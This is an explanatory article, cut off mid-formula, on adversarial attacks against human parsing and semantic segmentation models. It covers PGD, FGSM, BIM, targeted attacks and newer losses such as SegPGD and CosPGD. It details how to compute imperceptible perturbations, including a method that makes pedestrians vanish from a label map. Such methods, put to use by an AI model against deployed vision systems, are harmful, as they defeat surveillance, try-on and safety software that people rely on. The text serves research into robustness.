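# Adversarial attacks on human parsing models: how they work and why pixel-wise segmentation is vulnerable

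## What is human parsing, and what does it mean to attack it?

Human parsing is a computer-vision task in which a model labels every pixel in a picture of a person as a body part, a piece of clothing or background. It is a special case of semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel in images of any kind. An adversarial attack on a human parser is a change to the picture computed to make the parser output wrong labels, though a person may not notice the change. Most research on such attacks deals with segmentation in general, and few studies attack human parsers directly.

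### From a photograph to a label map

Suppose a photograph shows a woman in a red coat, jeans and white trainers in front of a shop. A good parser turns it into a label map, a second image of the same size that holds one class per pixel. The pixels of her face are labelled "face", those of her jeans "pants", those of her trainers "left shoe" and "right shoe", and those of the shop and the pavement "background". The classes describe the visible surface. Gong, Liang and colleagues (2017) note in *Look into Person* that an arm counts as an arm only where no clothing covers it, so her sleeves belong to the coat. Left and right are hard for a model to tell apart. The two arms are separate classes, but they look alike and sit at similar heights, as Liu, Choi and colleagues (2021) observe in *CDGNet*. A few pixels of skin are not enough to identify which arm is which, so the parser has to use the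 rest of the body.

To the network, the photograph is an array of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The first and largest stage, the backbone, turns this array into a coarser grid of features, each of which depends on a patch of the picture and its surroundings. Later layers combine the features, enlarge the grid to the size of the picture again and output one raw score per class at every pixel. These raw scores are the logits. For 20 classes and an input of 480 by 480 pixels, a common size for parsers, that makes 230,400 pixels and about 4.6 million logits. The softmax function converts the logits *z* of one pixel into probabilities,

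$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the pixel's label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

Suppose that at one pixel on the woman's sleeve the logit for "coat" is 6.0, the logit for "upper clothes" is 5.2 and the other 18 are far lower. The parser gives "coat" a probability of about 69% and labels the pixel correctly. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, here 0.8. If a change to the picture lowers the first logit by 0.5 and raises the second by 0.5, the margin falls to -0.2 and the parser labels the pixel "upper clothes".

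Developers train the network on pictures paired with correct label maps drawn by people. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, averaged over the pixels. The sleeve pixel above contributes about 0.37. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower this average.

### The Look Into Person dataset

Much of the work on single-person parsing uses Look Into Person (LIP), a dataset of 50,462 images. Each is a crop of one person from Microsoft COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. LIP has 19 human classes and a background class. Six of the 19 are body parts (hair, face, two arms and two legs), and the other 13 are things people wear, including coats, pants, gloves, scarves, sunglasses and a separate class for each shoe. The training set has 30,462 images and the validation set 10,000. The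 other 10,000 are test images whose labels the organisers keep secret, and most papers report scores on the validation set.

More than 100 trained students labelled the images over five months, according to *Look into Person* (Liang, Gong and colleagues, 2018), a longer paper on the same dataset. They used a tool that divides each image into small patches of similar colour. The organisers then checked every image a second time and kept about 50,000 of more than 60,000 submissions. The images are harder to parse than fashion photographs. Among them, 2,778 show the person from behind, 3,386 lack the head, and 21,028 (about 42%) show a person who is partly hidden.

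Other datasets divide the body differently. Pascal-Person-Part has seven classes including background and does not label clothing, while the fashion dataset ATR has 18 and includes belts and bags. *Part Segmentation of Human Meshes via Multi-View Human Parsing* (2025) describes the public parsing datasets as relatively small and their label sets as conflicting. Neither scores nor the damage done by an attack can therefore be compared across datasets.

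### Pixel accuracy and mean intersection over union

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the correct label. Intersection over union (IoU) is calculated for each class by dividing the number of pixels the parser correctly assigns to that class by the number that either belong to the class or are assigned to it. The mean over all classes is the mIoU, which can differ sharply from pixel accuracy.

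A 10-by-10-pixel picture might have 80 pixels of background, 14 of coat, 4 of face and 2 of shoe. In one case the parser mislabels only the shoe as background, and in another it mislabels the whole person as background.

| | True pixels | Shoe lost | Whole person lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU, background | 80 | 80/82 = 97.6% | 80/100 = 80% |
| IoU, coat | 14 | 14/14 = 100% | 0% |
| IoU, face | 4 | 4/4 = 100% | 0% |
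| IoU, shoe | 2 | 0/2 = 0% | 0% |
| mIoU | | 74.4% | 20% |
| Pixel accuracy | | 98% | 80% |

With the shoe gone, pixel accuracy is still 98%, because the shoe is only 2 pixels of 100. The mIoU drops by a quarter, because the shoe is one class of four. When the person disappears completely, accuracy is still 80%, which many readers would take for a fairly good result. The mIoU has its own bias, because it gives 2 pixels of shoe as much weight as 80 pixels of background. Benchmarks usually add up the pixel counts over all test images before calculating each class's IoU. This reduces the effect for a single picture, but rare and small classes still have the same weight as common ones.

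Real parsers show the same gap without any attacker. FCN-8s, an early segmentation network that Gong and colleagues trained on LIP, reached 76.06% pixel accuracy but only 28.29% mIoU. Its IoU was 78.02% for background, 2.16% for skirts and zero for scarves. Performance also drops near the boundaries between parts. *PRISM* (2026), which combines several large vision models in one network, reports a parsing mIoU of 71.18% over the whole image, 67.08% without the background class, and 47.85% in a narrow band along those boundaries. Two attacks with the same effect on pixel accuracy may therefore change the parsing of the person in very different ways, and readers can't tell which change occurred if a paper reports only accuracy.

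### CE2P, SCHP and the parsers of 2025 and 2026

CE2P, by Ruan and colleagues, is a widely used baseline built on ResNet-101, a 101-layer convolutional network. As Liu, Choi and colleagues describe it, CE2P combines fine-resolution features, context from the whole image and the edges between parts. It outputs two label maps and an edge map, and its training loss is the sum of a cross-entropy term for each. The second label map, which uses the edge features, is the final result.

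SCHP (Self-Correction for Human Parsing), which Li and colleagues published in 2020, builds on CE2P and changes how the model is trained. Hand-drawn labels contain mistakes, especially along boundaries. SCHP therefore trains in cycles. Each cycle averages the current model with earlier versions and uses the averaged model's predictions to refine the labels for the next cycle.

*SCHNet* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares both with a newer parser of the same name, which combines two large general-purpose models. SAM cuts images into precise regions but does not name them, while CLIP matches images with text but locates things coarsely. The classes in the table below come from that comparison, on the LIP validation set.

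| IoU on LIP (%) | CE2P | SCHP | SCHNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 87.67 | 88.36 | 89.28 |
| Face | 75.50 | 76.19 | 76.86 |
| Pants | 74.11 | 76.01 | 79.09 |
| Left shoe | 46.63 | 55.76 | 58.96 |
| Sunglasses | 32.73 | 40.72 | 43.56 |
| Scarf | 14.19 | 26.29 | 44.31 |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 53.10 | 58.62 | 62.98 |

Scores for background and face have barely changed since CE2P. The gains have come in small or uncommon items, which are still the weakest classes. Gong and colleagues attribute the low scores of such classes to the small size of their regions, but they include skirts, which are not small. Skirts probably also score low because they are rare and easily mistaken for the lower half of a dress.

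Published scores for the same model also vary slightly. Papers report 58.62%, 59.00% and 59.36% for SCHP on LIP, probably because some evaluations average predictions over flipped or rescaled copies of the image, so differences of less than a point deserve little weight. With such averaging, SCHNet reaches 64.25% mIoU and 90.04% pixel accuracy, which its paper calls a new state of the art. That comparison omits *Hulk* (2023), which reports 66.02% for a single model trained on about 30 million samples and eight tasks, including parsing, pose estimation and image captioning.

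Hulk is a human-centric foundation model, a large network trained on many pictures of people and then used for many tasks. The survey *Human-Centric Intelligence in the Era of Foundation Models* (2026) lists it alongside Sapiens2, a family of models from Meta with up to 5 billion parameters. Khirodkar, Wen and colleagues (2026) pretrained these models on a billion images of people and report 82.5% mIoU in *Sapiens2*. They measured this on their own test set of 5,000 images and 29 classes, including lips, tongue and eyeglasses, so it can't be compared directly with the LIP scores.

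On the same test, the best model of the first Sapiens generation reaches 58.2%. Much of the improvement comes from training on new labelled photographs from everyday settings and from a finer output resolution, both of which Khirodkar and colleagues credit. When they froze the pretrained networks and trained the same light decoder on top of each, the gap was far smaller, with the largest models of the two generations scoring 65.1% and 69.6%.

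All these scores describe unaltered photographs. A parser that leads on them need not lead once someone changes the picture on purpose.

### The threat model

Two attacks are comparable only if they have the same goal and the same limits. A threat model describes both. For a human parser, it has four parts: the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge, the region the attacker may change, and the budget.

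An untargeted attack succeeds at a pixel if the parser gives it any wrong label. For the sleeve pixel above, any of the other 19 classes would do, so the attack succeeds as soon as the margin falls below zero. A targeted attack is stricter because one chosen class has to beat all the others. Since a parser labels every pixel, the targeted attacker has to specify a whole label map, for instance one in which the coat becomes a dress while the face, legs and street keep their labels. To make a person vanish, the attacker sets the target to background everywhere. In the invented 100-pixel picture, erasing the person completely leaves pixel accuracy at 80%, while an untargeted attack that mislabels the whole background could lower it to 20% without changing the person's labels. Which attack is worse depends on what the label map is for. Swapping the left and right arm counts as an error in both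 metrics but may not matter to a clothing shop.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients, which indicate how each colour value of the picture affects the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard iterative attack, uses these gradients. Such access is realistic because researchers often publish their models. SCHNet, for example, keeps the public weights of SAM and CLIP frozen and trains additional modules around them, so an outsider already has a large share of the network. An attacker without the weights can compute the change on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one, which is called a transfer attack. Alternatively, the attacker can repeatedly send pictures to the parser and use its outputs to adjust the picture step by step. These query attacks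 need many attempts, so an operator can make them harder to carry out by limiting or monitoring requests.

The region an attack changes determines whether the attack can be carried out in the physical world. To change the whole image, an attacker needs access to the digital file before it reaches the parser. A change confined to the clothing could in principle be printed on fabric, which is the idea behind adversarial clothing textures. A patch is a small area, such as a sticker or a badge, in which the attacker can usually use any colours. Tests of patches should count only the pixels outside the patch, since wrong labels are expected under it. The patch can influence the prediction at a distant pixel only if it lies in that pixel's receptive field, the part of the image on which the prediction depends.

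For changes to the whole image, the budget sets how far any colour value may move. Image files usually store red, green and blue as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Networks mostly work with the same values divided by 255, which is why papers write budgets as fractions. A budget of 8/255 allows each value to rise or fall by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the full scale. If a pixel of the coat has the values 180, 40 and 50, the attacker may choose anything from 172 to 188 for red, from 32 to 48 for green and from 42 to 58 for blue. In symbols, the perturbation δ has to satisfy

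$$\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \tfrac{8}{255},$$

and the altered values must also stay between 0 and 255. This L-infinity bound limits the largest single change and places no limit on how many values change. A picture of 480 by 480 pixels has 691,200 colour values, and the attacker may shift every one of them by up to 8 steps. At the native resolution of Sapiens2, 1024 by 768, there are about 2.4 million. People usually overlook changes of this size in hair or patterned cloth. On a plain wall or a clear sky, they may see a faint grain. A patch has no such limit per value, and its budget is its area.

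### Who might attack a parser, and what is known about the harm

Label maps mostly serve as input to other software, so an error in them carries over into the next step. *Exploring the Robustness of Human Parsers Towards Common Corruptions* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) lists virtual try-on, generating new pictures of people, and person re-identification (matching one person across cameras) among the uses of parsing. In virtual try-on, the program must locate the edges of the customer's own coat before it can replace it. If the parser labels half of the coat as background, the new garment ends in the wrong place. Similarly, an image editor that uses a faulty label map to select hair or skin would recolour the wrong area.

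Posture analysis that relies on parsed body parts is similarly vulnerable. Gong and colleagues compute approximate joint positions directly from the labelled regions, so if a leg disappears from the map, the joint that depends on it is lost or moves.

The motive for causing such damage is harder to explain than the method. A customer gains nothing by spoiling her own fitting-room picture, so a saboteur would have to be a third party who can alter photographs before they reach the parser. Someone with that much access may have simpler ways to do harm.

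The opposite motive is more straightforward. The attacker is the person in the picture, who wants privacy. Liang and colleagues list video surveillance among the fields that could benefit from analyzing images of people, and a person under surveillance may want the model to label them as background. Someone who posts a portrait may want to stop strangers from cutting out the figure or changing the clothes. The person posting the portrait can alter every pixel, but the person in front of a camera controls only what they wear or carry, so their attack would have to be a fabric or a patch.

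These harms and benefits are suppositions based on how each application uses a label map, not on recorded attacks on working products. Experiments measure only the loss of accuracy on benchmark images, which is large even when the damage is accidental. Zhang and colleagues applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise, fog and JPEG compression, to the LIP validation images at five severity levels. Averaged over all of them, the mIoU of CE2P fell from 53.96% to 38.41%. The mIoU of SCHP fell from 59.00% to 39.30% under contrast changes alone. Nobody had tuned these distortions to the parser, and they are easy to see at the higher severity levels.

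## How can an invisible change to an image alter the label of a pixel?

Moving one colour value by 8 steps out of 255 has almost no effect on a parser's output. An attack moves hundreds of thousands of values at once, each in the direction that most increases the parser's error, and the small effects add up. The change in a single pixel's margin shows how large the total effect can become.

### The margin of one pixel

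Let *m*(*x*) be the margin of one pixel in the picture *x*. Its gradient has one entry per colour value, and the entry *g<sub>i</sub>* gives the rate at which the margin changes as value *i* rises. For a small perturbation δ, the change in the margin is approximately linear:

$$m(x+\delta) \approx m(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i.$$

The budget ε limits each δ<sub>i</sub> separately, so the attacker can choose each one without regard to the others. Where *g<sub>i</sub>* is positive, the attacker lowers the value by the full ε, and where it is negative, the attacker raises it by ε. Every value then reduces the margin by ε|*g<sub>i</sub>*|, and the lowest margin within the budget is approximately

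$$m(x) - \epsilon \sum_i |g_i|.$$

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that many tiny changes to an image can together change the label a model gives the whole image. The limit on the change to each pixel value stays the same however many values the image has, but each additional value can add to the total effect on the model's output.

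Here is an invented example. A pixel on the woman's coat has a margin of 3.0. If only one other class is in contention, the parser gives "coat" a probability of about 95%. Suppose that 10,000 input values influence this margin, roughly the colours in a patch 58 pixels wide and 58 high, and that the mean absolute gradient is 0.01 on a scale where colours run from 0 to 1. Changing one value by 8/255 then moves the margin by about 0.0003. The absolute gradients add up to 100, so changing all the values in the right directions lowers the margin by

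$$\tfrac{8}{255} \times 100 \approx 3.14.$$

The new margin is -0.14, so the parser mislabels the pixel. A budget of 7/255 would lower the margin by only 2.75, and the label would not change.

Real networks can be much more sensitive than this. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, attacked a general segmentation network trained on PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs. Its pixel accuracy fell from 93.4% on unaltered images to 70.0% at a budget of 0.25/255, 31.1% at 0.5/255 and 4.9% at 1/255, which is a single step in an ordinary 8-bit image file. In the linear approximation, a pixel with a margin of 3.0 can flip at a budget of 1/255 only if the absolute values of its gradients add up to at least 765.

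The mean gradient shrinks as images grow, because developers usually start training with smaller weights when a unit has more inputs. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) prove in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, in many common classifiers, the sum of absolute gradients before training still grows with the square root of the number of input values. Four times as many values would then make the network about twice as vulnerable. In their experiments this dependence persisted after training, though strong regularisation weakened it. For one pixel's label, the number of input values that matter also depends on the receptive field.

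### Why random noise of the same size does so little

Suppose that a coin toss decides whether each value in the invented example goes up or down by 8/255. About half of the changes raise the margin and the rest lower it, so the average effect is zero. If every gradient has a magnitude of exactly 0.01, the standard deviation of the total is

$$\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2} = \tfrac{8}{255} \times 1 \approx 0.03.$$

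The computed perturbation has 100 times that effect (100 is the square root of 10,000). The noise's effect would have to be almost 96 standard deviations from its average to flip the pixel.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove a more general version. They measure a perturbation by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. To change a label, noise in a random direction typically has to be about √*d* times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation, where *d* is the number of input values. For a color image of 480 by 480 pixels, that factor is about 830. The result requires that the boundary between the classes is not too curved. Even if the attacker is restricted to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the perturbation needs to be only about ten times the minimum length.

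An experiment on general segmentation networks shows the same contrast. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, computed perturbations that reduced the mIoU of one network, FCN-VGG, from 65.49% to 4.09%. When they randomly permuted the perturbations and added them to the same images, the mIoU was 65.47%. Shuffling preserves the size of the changes and destroys only their arrangement, so the arrangement must cause the damage.

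### One perturbation for the whole label map

A label map has one margin per pixel, and the attacker has only one perturbation with which to lower them all. The usual approach is to add up a loss over all pixels and search for the perturbation that makes the sum as large as possible. Croce and colleagues write the problem as

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_a L\big(f(x+\delta)_a,\, y_a\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon,\quad 0 \le x+\delta \le 1,$$

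where *f*(*x*+δ)<sub>a</sub> stands for the logits at pixel *a* and *y<sub>a</sub>* for its correct label. An attacker who has no hand-drawn label map can use the parser's own output on the unaltered picture instead.

The loss *L* is usually cross-entropy. When only two classes are in contention, it equals log(1 + e<sup>-m</sup>), so it rises as the margin *m* falls. For the sleeve pixel in the earlier example, it rises from 0.37 at a margin of 0.8 to 0.80 at a margin of -0.2. When cross-entropy is summed over many pixels, those that are already wrong can dominate the sum, a weakness that newer attacks correct.

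Sharing a perturbation forces compromises. Raising one red value near the edge of the coat might lower the margin of a coat pixel by 0.0003 and increase that of a background pixel beside it by 0.0001. Considering just these two margins, the attacker raises the value, and the background pixel becomes slightly safer. If *g<sub>a</sub>* is the gradient of the margin at pixel *a*, then

$$\Big\lVert \sum_a g_a \Big\rVert_1 \le \sum_a \lVert g_a \rVert_1,$$

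where the double bars with the subscript 1 denote the sum of absolute entries. Multiplied by ε, the left side is the largest reduction in the total margin that one shared perturbation can achieve in the linear approximation. The right side is what a separate perturbation for each pixel would achieve. The two are equal only if no input value helps some pixels and harms others. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, therefore describe segmentation as much harder to attack than classification. That difficulty concerns the search for a perturbation, and the 4.9% accuracy above shows that a strong search can still succeed at a tiny budget.

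### Projected gradient descent, step by step

PGD searches for the shared perturbation in small steps, each of which computes a new picture from the current one:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here *L* is the loss over the whole label map, α is the step size and Π puts the image back within the permitted range. As an example, suppose a pixel on the coat has a red value of 180, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2, all on the scale from 0 to 255.

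1. **Random start.** The attacker adds a random amount between -8 and 8 to every colour value. Suppose that the red value becomes 183.
2. **Gradient.** The attacker runs the parser on the current picture and calculates the loss. Backpropagation, the procedure that developers also use in training, then works back through the network and gives the derivative of the loss for every colour value in one pass.
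3. **Sign.** The attacker keeps only the sign of each derivative. Under an L-infinity budget, moving a value with a small derivative uses up nothing that another value could have used.
4. **Step.** Every value moves by 2 in the direction of its sign. If the derivative is positive, the red value rises to 185.
5. **Clip.** Any value below 172 or above 188 returns to the nearer limit, and the same happens at the ends of the colour scale, 0 and 255.

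The attacker repeats the last four steps for a fixed number of iterations. If the red value's derivative stays positive, the value rises to 187 and then to 189, which clipping reduces to 188. If the derivative becomes negative, the value moves back down.

The random start lets the attacker run PGD several times and keep the best result. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used 100,000 starts for each of several images from two small classification datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at perturbations that were far apart but had very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would find much better ones. Their evidence comes from whole-image classifiers and does not show that summed cross-entropy is the right loss for a label map.

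### The older attacks FGSM and BIM

PGD grew out of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues derived from their linear argument. FGSM takes one step of the full size ε from the original picture:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

If the loss were exactly linear, this attack would be the best possible, and repeating it would gain nothing. The method needs only one gradient, and Goodfellow and colleagues' main evidence for the linear explanation was that it worked at all.

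Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single step with many small ones. Their basic iterative method (BIM) starts at the original picture, changes each value by 1 out of 255 per step and clips the result each time. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 for a budget of ε = 8. Mądry and colleagues recognised the repeated step as projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method of constrained optimisation. Their attack is almost the same as BIM but starts from random points.

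### Where the linear picture fails

If the loss were linear, a larger budget would always make FGSM stronger. Kurakin and colleagues tested this on 50,000 images from ImageNet, a large classification dataset. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but accuracy then stayed about the same until the budget reached 32/255. Similarly, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports error rates of 63% to 69% for FGSM at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. An iterative attack in the same paper caused errors on more than 99% of images.

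One large step wastes part of the budget because the gradient at the original picture is accurate only nearby. Many networks are piecewise linear, and the slope changes from one piece to the next. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed the straight line from an image to its FGSM version and found that it crosses many pieces, typically more than a line in a random direction does. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, however, found that predictions based on the gradient alone closely matched the damage they measured. These findings are compatible because a line can cross many pieces without the slope changing much. The linear argument can therefore still explain most of the damage.

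*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) expresses both parts in one bound:

$$|L(x+\delta) - L(x)| \le |\delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(x)| + \gamma(\epsilon, x).$$

The first term on the right is the linear prediction, and γ is the largest error of that prediction anywhere within the budget. The size of γ depends on how the network is trained. Training the paper's classifiers on one-step attacks made the loss surface highly non-linear. The resulting model had 84.42% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.0% under a stronger attack at 8/255, so testing with FGSM alone can make a defenceless model look safe. *Batch-in-Batch* (2024) also reports this effect, with ten-step attacks becoming much more successful than one-step attacks against the same two classifiers during training.

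The margin can be nonlinear even if every logit is linear, because it depends on which wrong class currently has the highest logit. For example, "upper clothes" might be the runner-up at a coat pixel but be unable to overtake "coat" within the budget, while "dress" could. The gradient of the margin initially points towards "upper clothes", so the attack may get stuck pursuing a class it cannot reach. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) simulated this problem with a million random linear classifiers. With three classes and two random starts, PGD succeeded in only 96.16% of the cases in which a successful perturbation existed, while running a separate attack towards each wrong class always succeeded. Covering every possibility for a label map with 20 classes would take more than 19 such runs, since each pixel may have a different class within reach.

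Because the slope changes, PGD recalculates the gradient after every small step. It also updates the runner-up label at each pixel, though it can still get stuck. A moderate number of steps is enough against undefended segmentation models. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested 76 general segmentation models with PGD and two of its variants, and 20 iterations at 8/255 made almost all of them fail completely. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) reports that its own variant reduces mIoU to below 3% within ten iterations at the same budget.

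### Targeted attacks

An untargeted attack increases the loss for the correct labels. A targeted attack reduces the loss for labels that the attacker has chosen, so both the label and the sign in the update change:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y^{\text{target}})\big)\Big).$$

If the target for the sleeve pixel is "dress", lowering the loss makes that class more likely. The attack needs both the minus sign and the target label. Using the minus sign with the correct label would make the parser more confident in the right answer, while using the plus sign with the target label would make "dress" less likely.

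In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017), Fischer, Kumar and colleagues used this update to hide pedestrians in Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. They attacked FCN8, a general segmentation network rather than a human parser. For each pixel that the network had labelled "person", they set the target to the class of the nearest pixel with another label, so that the road or a building would fill the gap. For all other pixels, they used the network's original labels as targets. At a budget of about 10/255, the attack hid more than 85% of the person pixels and preserved the labels of more than 97% of the rest.

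When the perturbation was erased everywhere except on the people, the model still mislabeled most of the person pixels. With small perturbation budgets, though, it mislabeled fewer of them than it had under the full perturbation.

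## Why does the standard attack stall on a whole label map, and how do newer attacks fix it?

PGD raises the total cross-entropy over all pixels. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the total can keep growing through pixels that are already mislabeled while the others stay correct. Newer attacks change how much each pixel counts toward the total. Researchers tested the attacks in this section on general segmentation networks, not on human parsers, but parsers output the same kind of label map and usually train with cross-entropy too, so PGD should have the same weakness against them.

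### Pixels that are already wrong have the most influence

Suppose a parser gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 at a pixel on the woman's coat and 0.01 at a pixel on her shoe. The coat pixel is still labeled correctly, but the shoe pixel is already mislabeled. If only two classes are in contention at each pixel, the margins are about 2.2 and -4.6. The attacker gains by flipping the coat pixel but not by lowering the shoe pixel's margin further.

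Croce and colleagues worked out how strongly each pixel affects the shared perturbation. By the chain rule, the gradient of the total loss is

$$\nabla_x \sum_a L_a = \sum_a \sum_k \frac{\partial L_a}{\partial z_{a,k}}\,\nabla_x z_{a,k},$$

where *z<sub>a,k</sub>* is the logit of class *k* at pixel *a*. The last factor describes how the logit responds to the colours of the picture, which depends on the network. The factor before it depends only on the loss and the logits. For cross-entropy, it is *p<sub>k</sub>* for a wrong class and *p<sub>y</sub>* - 1 for the correct class *y*. Its size on the correct logit is therefore 0.1 for the coat pixel and 0.99 for the shoe pixel, so the pixel that no longer matters has almost ten times the influence.

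The same holds when the gradients on all the logits count. For *K* classes, Croce and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2 \;\le\; \lVert\nabla_z L\rVert_2^2 \;\le\; (1-p_y)^2 + (1-p_y).$$

With 20 classes, the gradient's length is between 0.10 and 0.33 for the coat pixel and between 1.02 and 1.40 for the shoe pixel. Both bounds rise as the probability of the correct class falls, so the most badly mislabelled pixels have the most influence.

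Suppose, for example, that raising one red value by one step lowers the coat pixel's margin by 0.002 and raises the shoe pixel's margin by 0.001. This adds about 0.0002 to the coat pixel's loss and subtracts about 0.001 from the shoe pixel's. PGD therefore lowers the red value, which makes the coat pixel harder to misclassify. PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, so the coat pixel has no effect on this step.

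In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tracked the loss during attacks and found that mislabelled pixels accounted for most of it. They concluded that a rising loss is a poor measure of an attack's progress in segmentation and used the share of mislabelled pixels instead. PGD does make progress, but slowly. Against one adversarially trained network on Cityscapes, it reduced mIoU to 28.79% after 10 iterations, 17.3% after 20, 9.29% after 40 and 3.95% after 100. A test that stopped after 10 iterations would therefore have overstated the network's robustness, giving an mIoU about seven times as high as the 100-iteration test.

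### Leaving out the wrong pixels, and bringing them back

The oldest remedy predates this analysis. In 2017, Xie and colleagues introduced Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which at each iteration considers only the set *T* of pixels that still have the right label. It raises

$$\sum_{a \in T} \big(z_{a,y'} - z_{a,y}\big),$$

where *y'* is a wrong class. The attacker draws one wrong class at random for each correct class in the picture, so all coat pixels might move towards "hat". The loss uses logits directly, which gives every pixel in *T* the same weight however confident the model is. The gradient on the correct logit has a size of 1 for the coat pixel and 0 for the shoe pixel.

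DAG also updates the image differently from PGD. At each iteration, it scales the gradient so that its largest entry is half a colour step, then adds it to the image. It stops when no pixel is labelled correctly or after 200 iterations. It sets no fixed limit on the total perturbation.

Once a pixel leaves *T*, nothing keeps it wrong. A later step that flips the coat pixel may return the shoe pixel to its correct label. Gu and colleagues report that ignoring wrong pixels works poorly for this reason, and that giving them a small fixed weight does not always help either. Their attack, SegPGD, changes the weight as it runs. At iteration *t* of *T*, it uses

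$$L = (1-\lambda_t)\sum_{\text{correct}} L_a + \lambda_t \sum_{\text{wrong}} L_a, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{t-1}{2T},$$

where *L<sub>a</sub>* is the cross-entropy at pixel *a* and *T* now stands for the number of iterations. In the first iteration, λ is zero and only correct pixels count. By the last, it is almost one half and all pixels count about equally, as in PGD. The late iterations are meant to hold on to what the early ones gained. Gu and colleagues also tried a logarithmic and an exponential schedule and found them similarly effective.

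For the two example pixels, SegPGD reverses the priority only briefly. The shoe pixel's gradient starts at 0 and the other pixel's at 0.1, but in a run of 300 iterations, the shoe pixel has the larger gradient again from iteration 57, when λ passes 0.092. SegPGD multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy gradient by a factor that depends only on the iteration and on whether the label is right, so a pixel that has barely flipped gets the same factor as one that is far from flipping back.

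### Weights that follow the model's confidence

Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, objected to this hard division. In the first iteration of SegPGD, a pixel with a probability of 0.51 for the correct class and 0.49 for its only rival counts in full. If the two probabilities swap, the pixel does not count at all. CosPGD instead multiplies the cross-entropy at each pixel by the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, written as a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. This weight is

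$$w = \frac{p_y}{\sqrt{\sum_k p_k^2}}.$$

The weight is 0.72 for the pixel just above one half and 0.69 for the pixel just below. With two classes, the coat pixel has a weight of 0.99 and the shoe pixel 0.01, so their gradients become about 0.099 and 0.010. The coat pixel now has ten times the influence of the shoe pixel, the reverse of what happens under PGD.

These figures treat the weight as a constant when the attacker computes the gradient. The formula in *CosPGD* places the weight inside the gradient. Differentiating it too would reverse the attack's direction on the shoe pixel, raising the probability of its correct label towards about 0.4. The predicted label would still be wrong, but by a much smaller margin. Such implementation details may account for some of the differences between published results.

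Agnihotri and colleagues prove that a small change in the prediction changes the weight only slightly, which should make the steps more consistent between iterations. For a targeted attack, they weight each pixel by one minus its similarity to the target, so that pixels still far from the chosen label count most. Because the weight is continuous, the method can also be used for tasks where predictions aren't simply right or wrong, such as estimating the motion between two video frames.

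Croce and colleagues returned to the hard division with masked cross-entropy, which sets the loss of every wrong pixel to zero:

$$L_{\text{masked}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{label correct}]\cdot(-\log p_y).$$

Under masked cross-entropy, the coat pixel keeps its gradient of 0.1 and the shoe pixel has none. Among the pixels that are still classified correctly, the loss gives more weight to those closest to flipping, while DAG weights them all equally. A pixel with a probability of 0.6 for its correct class, for example, has a gradient of 0.4, four times that of the coat pixel.

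Masked cross-entropy is SegPGD with λ held at zero, a setting that Gu and colleagues had rejected. Croce and colleagues acknowledge the risk that pixels switch back and forth, yet this loss gave the lowest pixel accuracy of five single attacks in 11 of their 18 settings. They suggest that it works better with a large budget, because the attack pushes misclassified pixels so far past the boundary that they seldom return, so it can safely drop them from the loss. With a small budget, many pixels stay near the boundary, and the loss still needs to include them.

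For small budgets they propose the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If *p* is the prediction, *e* the correct answer and *m* = (*p* + *e*)/2 their midpoint, then

$$L_{\text{JS}} = \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(e\,\|\,m).$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, averages the logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities. Unlike cross-entropy, the Jensen-Shannon divergence has an upper limit. The size of its gradient on the correct logit is

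$$\tfrac12\,p_y(1-p_y)\log\frac{1+p_y}{p_y},$$

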